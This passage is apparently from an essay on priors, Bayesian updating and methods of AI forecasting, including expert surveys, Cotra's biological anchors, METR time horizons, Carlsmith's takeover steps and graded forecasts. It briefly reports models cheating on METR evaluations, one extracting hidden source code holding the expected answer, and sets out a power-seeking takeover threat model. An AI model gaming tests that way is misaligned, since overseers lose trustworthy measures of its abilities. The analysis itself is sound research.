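Each additional bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that needs 20 more bits than its rival starts out about a million times less probable.

This seems to count against the simulation hypothesis, which adds an outer world, its inhabitants and their computer to the world we know. Kipping accepts that even odds may therefore be too generous to it. But the laws of the outer world might be very simple. If those laws produce beings who simulate us, a program that runs the outer world will also produce ours, and the only other information needed is where to find us in its output. Nobody can tell whether that program is longer than one for an unsimulated universe, because nobody knows the outer laws. Even if we knew them, no general method could find the shortest program in every case.

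*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) uses this approach instead of simply counting simulated and unsimulated lives. It argues that simulators would have to approximate physics, so a simulated mind's state would in principle contain enough information to identify it as simulated. The simulated person would not have enough computing power to use that information.

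The length of a program also depends on the programming language. A translator lets a program written in one language run in another, so for any hypothesis the two lengths differ by at most the length of the translator. This difference matters less as data accumulates, but it matters a great deal when data is scarce. If the translator takes 100 bits, the same hypothesis could have a weight about 10^30 times smaller in one language than in the other. Someone could even design a language in which "this world is a simulation" is a single short command. Choosing a language is therefore much like choosing between length and volume in the cube factory. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, describes the difficulty in the cube factory as explaining which possibilities are similar enough to deserve equal priors.

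Favoring simplicity can also mislead AI forecasters. Suppose a measure of AI performance has doubled every year for six years. The simplest curve through the points keeps doubling forever, while a curve that levels off takes at least one more number to describe. But if the measure depends on electricity or money, it cannot double forever.

### Hypotheses that fit anything

Huemer has a different argument against sceptical hypotheses, based on what they predict. He targets the hypothesis that you are a brain in a vat and scientists produce all your experiences. A broad version of this hypothesis doesn't specify what kind of experiences they produce, so it predicts almost nothing.

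Huemer illustrates this with a computer program that gave every dot in a 1,000-by-1,000 grid a random colour. All 200 images he generated looked like static. Similarly, nearly all the sequences of experiences a brain could have would be meaningless noise. One could object that scientists would choose the experiences rather than produce them at random. Huemer replies that they might want to produce pleasure, comedy or the sensation of purple, and that their equipment might cause delays or visible errors. Only a few combinations of motives, skill and equipment would give the brain an ordinary life in the early twenty-first century.

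The sceptic can instead adopt a narrow version of the hypothesis, on which the scientists are extremely skilled and want to simulate exactly this kind of life. This predicts our experiences well but has a lower prior. Suppose the broad hypothesis has a prior of 10 percent and would produce a coherent, ordinary life one time in 1,000. The narrow version then has a prior of

0.1 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

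The sceptic has moved the factor of 1,000 from the likelihood to the prior without getting rid of it. Huemer gave the same answer in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value* when a critic asked why we should not compare the real world with a simulation of the real world.

The argument works well against a deceiver about whom we know nothing, but less well against Bostrom, who suggests that posthumans may simulate ordinary human lives out of interest in their ancestors. Large numbers could also outweigh Huemer's factor. If there are a million simulated histories for each unsimulated one, and only one in 1,000 contains ordinary lives, simulated people with such lives still outnumber unsimulated people by 1,000 to 1. Huemer's argument does show that Bostrom needs evidence about what simulators want. But Huemer's list of possible motives also relies on indifference, since he has to judge which ways of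 dividing them are natural.

Like the broad hypothesis, a vague forecast such as "AI will transform society at some point" fits so many outcomes that none of them supports it much. Suppose one forecaster gives human-level AI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2035, and another spreads her credence evenly over a century, or 1 percent per year. If it arrives in 2035, that favours the first forecaster's view by 20 to 1, though the first forecaster also took a greater risk of being wrong.

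### When evidence overcomes the prior

People with different priors will come to agree if they all give the true hypothesis a prior above zero (no evidence can raise a prior of zero), keep getting evidence with likelihood ratios well away from 1, and roughly agree on those ratios.

Davidson's formula shows how slowly estimates with different starting probabilities can converge. An optimist who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/50 and a sceptic who starts with 1/1,000 differ by a factor of 20. After 70 years without human-level AI, their estimates for the next year are 1/120 and 1/1,070, which still differ by a factor of 9. After 5,000 years, they would be 1/5,050 and 1/6,000, a factor of about 1.2. One more year without human-level AI favours Davidson's preferred prior over Laplace's by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01.

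Agreement about catastrophe would take much stronger evidence. The ends of Freitas-Groff's range, 1/10,000 and 1/6, differ by a factor of about 2,000 in odds. If two people start at those ends and both see evidence of danger with a likelihood ratio of 10, their credences become 0.1 percent and 67 percent, so the gap in percentage points grows. A likelihood ratio of one million would make both at least 99 percent confident, but evidence that strong might not arrive until the catastrophe was under way.

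Choosing a starting probability for the simulation hypothesis is harder still. *1% Skepticism* defends a credence of about 1 percent in all radically sceptical scenarios combined, including dreams and deceived brains in vats. Someone who applied that figure to a perfect simulation would give it odds about 100 times lower than someone who started from Kipping's even odds, and no observation of the simulated world would narrow that gap.

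Forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability have the best prospects, because new evidence arrives every month. Their main obstacle is disagreement about likelihood ratios, as in the example of the AI-run shop. Two forecasters can watch the same demonstration, both apply Bayes' rule correctly, and end up further apart than they started.

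## How AI forecasts are built and what drives their answers

AI forecasters tend to survey experts, estimate how much computing power the technology needs, extend a trend, or split a catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities. Few start from a prior and multiply it by likelihood ratios. With each of these more common methods, one or two assumptions can move a predicted date by decades or change a risk estimate severalfold.

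### Asking the researchers

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked one group when it would be feasible for unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called "high-level machine intelligence". They asked another group when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply, which they called "full automation of labour". Both questions left out work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

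The combined survey answers gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task by 2047 and that all occupations could be automated by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a consistent respondent should date the automation of all occupations no later than that of all tasks. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also put occupations more than 60 years after tasks.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations produced different dates. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about that last job may have made full automation seem further away. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suspects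 that many respondents had never considered the question and made up an answer on the spot. He compares them to the public in a 2010 poll, where more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" serve.

The survey also asked for forecasts in two ways. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of reaching a milestone, and the other half gave the probability of reaching it within fixed numbers of years. Respondents put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away when asked the first way and 34 years away when asked the second.

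Turning these answers into one date takes two more steps. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the three points each respondent gave, then averaged the curves' probabilities for every year. Adamczewski (2024) checked both steps in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. The type of curve Grace and colleagues used can match two points exactly but not always three. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to that person's answers gave 99.98 percent. When Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points, though, the overall result barely changed.

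The choice of average matters much more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2060 at 0, 1, 2, 50 and 97 percent. The mean is 30 percent and the median is 2 percent. For distant years the mean falls below the median, because most people are nearly certain of automation by then and a few doubters pull the mean down. The mean probability of full automation of occupations does not reach 80 percent until 2843. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse still, because a few respondents gave such enormous numbers that the mean date for a 50 percent chance was about 784,000 years away.

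Adamczewski pools the two questions and takes the median, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He has little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and prefers it mainly for convenience. He is more confident that summaries should show how much the experts disagree. The middle half of them gave probabilities from 1 to 60 percent for 2048.

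The wording of the milestone has the largest effect on the survey's answer, shifting it by 69 years. Adamczewski finds that the date for tasks has received far more coverage than the date for occupations, so most readers have seen only the earlier, task-based date.

### Estimating the computing power

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when someone could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model first estimates how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the methods of 2020:

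training operations = F × H × D

Here F is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much data as a human does in one second. H is the "horizon length", roughly how many subjective seconds pass before one can tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. H might be seconds for a model that answers customers' questions and years for one that plans like a company director. D is how much data the model needs, measured in horizons, and it grows with the model's size.

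Cotra sets F at around 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. With a horizon H of 30 seconds and 3 × 10^14 horizons of data, the total is about 10^32 operations. A horizon 1,000 times longer would take 1,000 times as many operations. She considers anything from one second to several years plausible for H, and calls H her biggest source of uncertainty.

She also used other comparisons with biology. The research group Epoch AI summarises her six anchors and the weight she gave each:

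| Anchor | Typical number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |

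The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

The other half of the model estimates when anyone could afford that much computation. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that, from 2025, spending would double every two years until a single training run cost 1 percent of the largest economy's annual output. Together, the two halves gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100.

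In 2026, Alexander revisited the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, relying on John Crox's 2025 report card on a later version by Davidson. Cotra and Davidson had both expected "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI's data it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra was close on spending and prices, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent.

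A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. Reaching the medium-horizon figure requires 300 billion times as many, which takes about 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year. Correcting only the rate for algorithms raises growth to about 8.3-fold a year and cuts the time to between 12 and 13 years. By comparison, switching from the medium horizon to the short or long one moves the date by about four and a half years at the original rate. Cotra's own median was later than this calculation suggests, partly because she expected growth to slow. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version, it gave a date of 2030.

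Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not work directly on a model that nobody had built. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 program was an easy task.

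Researchers still disagree about the corrected figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates of a three- or fourfold gain each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. That range measures how quickly the compute needed to match a given level of ability falls, which may differ from how quickly the best models improve. If the lower end applied to the best models, the 21 years in the calculation above would shrink to six or seven.

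Cotra estimated how far 2020 algorithms fell short of the brain partly by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. David Schneider-Joseph points out in a comment in *Open Thread 422* that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. That is a serious problem for a model in which algorithms improve every year, although a tenfold error in this estimate would move the forecast date by only about one year at the measured rate of growth.

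### Extending a trend

A forecaster can avoid guessing how much computation human-level AI needs by measuring what AI systems already do. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the next step, which is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

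P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the time a person takes and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent, so h is the model's "50 percent time horizon".

A horizon of 16 hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, not that the model works for 16 hours. The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. If s is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on four-hour tasks and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about ten minutes.

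By the middle of 2026 the measure no longer gave a clear value for the strongest models. METR (2026) had enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but 31 of them take people eight hours or longer and only five take 16 hours or more. The set could therefore barely distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 100-hour horizon. The models also cheated. In a June evaluation, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

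Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports three horizons for these runs, each from a different way of scoring them. METR considers none of them robust. The table shows when each horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, if it doubled every seven months or every four. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives the seven-month figure, for 2019 to 2025, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the four-month figure.

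| How cheating counts | Horizon in June 2026 | Time to 2,000 hours, doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 52 months | 30 months |
| Left out | 71 hours | 34 months | 19 months |
| As success | over 270 hours | under 20 months | under 12 months |

All six answers assume that the doubling time stays constant. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* argues that the trend probably depends on exponential growth in computing power, so it would slow if companies ran short of money, chips or electricity. AI could also speed up its own development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses a METR report on how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. Newsroom America puts that acceleration at perhaps a factor of two. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation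 implies superintelligence within a year. The paper on slowdowns excludes this possibility by assumption. A straight extrapolation falls between a slowdown and a speed-up, but it isn't necessarily the most likely outcome.

The forecaster must also assume that success on test tasks carries over to ordinary work. A computer can check most test tasks, which makes them easy to score and easy to train on, since developers can reward a model each time it succeeds. But many jobs involve decisions that nobody can judge quickly, such as which research project to start.

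Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). According to Newsroom America, they added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when they asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

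Given these results, a forecaster who predicts a 2,000-hour horizon by 2029 needs a further argument before predicting that AI will do a year of an office worker's job by then. The results do not show that the trend in time horizons is wrong.

### Multiplying the steps

Forecasters have no trend to extend when estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith instead divided the path to an AI takeover by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

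| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI that plans and acts on its plans | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that behave as intended are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in harmful ways | 65% | 14% |
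| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He later raised his overall estimate to about 10 percent.

The multiplication is sound because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. The estimate depends on whether the list covers every path to catastrophe and whether people adjust each number for the earlier steps. Someone who gives 80 percent at every step gets 26 percent with six steps and 11 percent with ten. Splitting the same path into more steps should not change the overall probability, because each smaller step should be more likely, but people may not raise their numbers enough.

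Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, objects to using a single number for each step when people are so unsure of its value. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate six similar steps, this time assuming that human-level AI is invented and setting no deadline. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7 percent risk. For the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the result is 29.6 percent. Nearly all the difference came from one step, whether AI that had started to cause damage would go on to disempower humanity.

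Bates then drew one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. In about half of these simulations the risk was below 3 percent, and in about 5 percent of them it was 50 percent or more. His explanation is that low and high answers do not cancel out in a product. For example, four steps at 60 percent each give 13 percent, which a fifth step at 10 percent cuts to 1.3 percent and one at 100 percent leaves unchanged. To summarise the simulations, he multiplies their odds together, takes the 5,000th root (the geometric mean) and converts the result back into a probability, which gives 1.6 percent.

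Bates is partly right, because we may well live in a world with less risk than the average suggests. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. The overall risk is then 1, 9, 9 or 81 percent. Multiplying the two average chances gives 50% × 50%, or 25 percent, and the risk is below that in three of the four cases.

His choice of average is harder to defend. If there were 400 planets, 100 for each of the four cases, catastrophe would strike about 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 of them, or 25 percent. The geometric mean of the odds gives 12.5 percent, and anyone who priced insurance at that rate would lose money. When the steps vary independently, the ordinary mean of the products equals the product of the means, so spreading out the estimates does not by itself lower the risk one should bet on. Most of the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent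 comes from changing the kind of average.

One could defend Bates by saying that he was combining people's opinions, not possible worlds. The geometric mean gives more weight to a forecaster who is confident that the risk is tiny, and that forecaster may have good reason to be confident. In Adamczewski's example, two forecasts of 1 and 10 percent have an ordinary mean of 5.5 percent and a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 3.2 percent. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1 percent, the ordinary mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean drops to 1.0 percent. Adamczewski considers the geometric mean suitable only if extreme forecasts should be taken at face value. Bates changed answers of 0 percent to 1 percent, because a single zero would have reduced the average to zero.

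Drawing each answer separately also mixes different people's views. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to make safe may also think it will be hard to contain. If the two steps in the small example always had the same chance, the risk would be either 1 or 81 percent, and the average would rise from 25 to 41 percent. How the steps depend on one another can therefore change the answer as much as the estimates themselves do.

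### Why current dates differ

Prominent forecasts made in 2026 differ by about two decades. In November, Digg reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at over 50 percent, provisionally 65 percent. In October, The Free Press Journal reported that his co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives much later dates, from a panel of experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May.

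| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2026 | AI can do the kinds of mental tasks that people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it comes this century |
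| Experts, 2026 | The same | Median of 2050, if it comes this century |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |

The panel's dates are conditional on the milestone being reached this century, so they are earlier than unconditional dates would be. For example, an expert might see an 80 percent chance that it will be reached this century and, assuming it is, give 2050 as the median date. That expert sees only a 40 percent chance overall that it will be reached by 2050.

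Different definitions could explain much of the gap between Legg's forecast and the panel's. A system could match a typical person at most mental tasks and still perform worse than the top tenth of lawyers, and one such occupation would be enough to delay the panel's milestone. In the 2023 survey, a smaller change in wording moved the forecast date by 69 years.

Differences in standard and timing do not explain why Hassabis's date is about 20 years earlier than the panel's. He has proposed testing whether a system given only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which is a higher standard than outperforming most professionals and should make his date later. AI also improved between the spring poll and his statement in October, but a few months of progress would have to change people's views a great deal to account for the gap. He and the panel must therefore disagree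 about how fast AI will improve, and perhaps about how soon success on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest of human work.

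## How AI forecasts have fared, and how to score those not yet settled

Events have now settled some shorter-range AI forecasts. Most forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics, coding and other work that a computer can check. Their forecasts of AI's effects on employment and economic growth have been more accurate, because they expected little change and there has been little so far.

### Famous problems in mathematics

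In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. By 2024, mathematicians had solved only one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem of this kind. Their median answer was about 2054.

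Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has run since June 2025, expected a solution sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30 percent, and another quarter above 81 percent.

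*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters still saw only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems that year. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours. In August, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (Howlett) had reported that Anthropic's AI, Claude, could not prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians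 confirmed the proof the day after its release. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

Events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in 20, so the summer forecast alone does not prove that the forecasters were careless. The outcome does favour anyone who gave the event a 50 percent chance over those forecasters, by a likelihood ratio of 10, but few people did. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave it 7 percent by the end of 2027.

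The score also depends on the wording of the question. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not seek the prize. If the question had been whether the Clay institute would pay a prize for an AI's solution in 2026, a forecast of 5 percent would score very well, even if the forecaster had badly misjudged what AI could do.

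### Benchmarks and revenue

Epoch AI reviewed forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, with human experts at 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
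| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for benchmarks were fairly good. The largest miss was on Cybench, partly because many respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey supplied an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Even starting from the actual figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, respondents who expected revenue to double or triple would have forecast at most $19.2 billion, whereas it grew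 4.8-fold.

Other groups did worse on benchmarks. In mid-2025, the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. Todd, who joined the panel that August, predicted 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 94 percent in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast was well above the average forecast, at 23 percent by the end of 2026. AI reached 53 percent a year earlier.

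Todd compares several groups' AI forecasts over 18 months. He finds that the public and superforecasters (people selected for a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on geopolitics) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and most concern benchmarks and revenue, so his ranking may not hold for other subjects.

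He gives two reasons for his errors. AI began improving faster in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores grow. A score that rises from 2 to 4 percent in a year may be doubling annually, in which case it will later rise from 10 to 20 percent in the same amount of time. It is natural to expect a gain of only two points the next year instead.

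### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over programming and then, during 2027, develop into superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, check its predictions for 2025 and compare the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. If AI takes 18 months to reach a level that it reaches in 12 months in the scenario, the actual pace is 12/18, or 67 percent, of the scenario's.

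They put the overall pace at about 65 percent and raised this to about 75 percent in July 2026 after more data came in. Todd gives a range of 70 to 90 percent. The results varied widely between predictions. The scenario had AI scoring 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72 percent, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion when the scenario had $18 billion. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the scenario's $38 billion for the largest company.

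The grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average over categories of prediction, which gives between 58 and 66 percent. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. For the length of coding tasks, they get 66 percent with the curve they first published, which contained an error, and 104 percent with the curve their model should have produced. Forecasters who grade themselves have some freedom in such choices, but Lifland and Kokotajlo published their predictions and verdicts in a spreadsheet that anyone can check.

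At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the rise to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both estimates assume that the 65 percent figure, which was measured on revenue and test scores, also applies to the events of the scenario's last year, which are unlike anything observed so far.

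### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Between 2014 and 2023, the number of radiologists in the United States grew 17 percent, from 30,723 to 36,024. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. By September 2026, the site had settled five of the eleven prominent predictions it follows, and four of the five had failed. The other three failures came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one successful prediction came from Yudkowsky, who bet that AI would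 win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

The ledger's four failures out of five seem to contradict Todd's view that company leaders were only slightly too fast, partly because the two score predictions differently. If a leader predicts something for December 2025 and it happens in June 2026, it counts as a failure in the ledger but a six-month error for Todd. Todd suggests that when leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. The ledger is also a deliberate selection of the loudest predictions, which are probably less accurate than most.

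Hinton predicted what software would be able to do, but his score in the ledger depends on how many radiologists there are. Even if software could read scans better than people, radiologists could still have plenty of work, because hospitals also need someone to talk to patients and take legal responsibility.

Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd reports that they were right. This is weak evidence about who understands AI best, because Todd, who expected fast progress, also expected most of the economy to carry on as usual for a while. The outcome was about as likely on his view as on a sceptic's (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

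### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They answered 172 questions and spent four months trying to change one another's minds. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent.

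The participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if everyone updated on evidence by Bayes' rule. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they have little risk of an embarrassing score. As support, they report that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

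By 2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

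On AI, the experts were closer than the superforecasters. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
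| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

### One error or many?

If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply their ratios, and the product would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four. A forecaster who learned only the MATH result would have good reason to expect high scores on the other tests too, so those results would add less evidence than their ratios in the table imply. If the outcomes had a single cause, all four together would be about as strong as evidence as one of them, with a ratio of between 2 and 4.

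There is good evidence that the underestimates of benchmark progress had a common cause. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar compares the tournament's forecasts of what drives AI progress with Epoch AI's estimates. Superforecasters expected algorithms to become 23 to 58 percent more efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimated 62 to about 350 percent. Superforecasters also expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year, while Epoch AI estimated 34 to 91 percent. Someone who assumes growth rates that low will underestimate progress on almost every benchmark.

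The same participants overestimated progress in clean energy, so their error was not a general pessimism about technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Forecasts about AI have not always been too low, either. In an earlier tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus, participants underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, the number of AI publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. When Alexander compared researchers' 2016 forecasts of 32 AI milestones with events about six years later, he judged them "just right" overall.

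The recent misses on benchmarks are therefore best read as mostly one mistake, underestimating the speed of progress on checkable tasks. A forecaster whose predictions were too low on ten benchmarks should raise her estimate of that speed once. But if she raises all her forecasts and progress then slows, they will all be too high.

### Why short-range accuracy may not carry over

The tournament was partly meant to find out whether people who forecast the next few years well also share a view of the distant future. If the most accurate participants had all given extinction a low probability, that would have been some reason to believe them. But the institute found that the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

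In Epoch AI's survey, too, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether reaching them brings us closer to replacing human workers.

Short-range forecasting may also teach habits that fail over longer periods. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* suggests that forecasters learn to expect slow change, which is usually right over a few months. Suppose a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 2 percent every year while another says zero. The second gets a slightly better score in every year without the disaster. The chance of 20 years in a row without it is 67 percent, so the forecaster who ignored the danger will probably have the better record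 after two decades.

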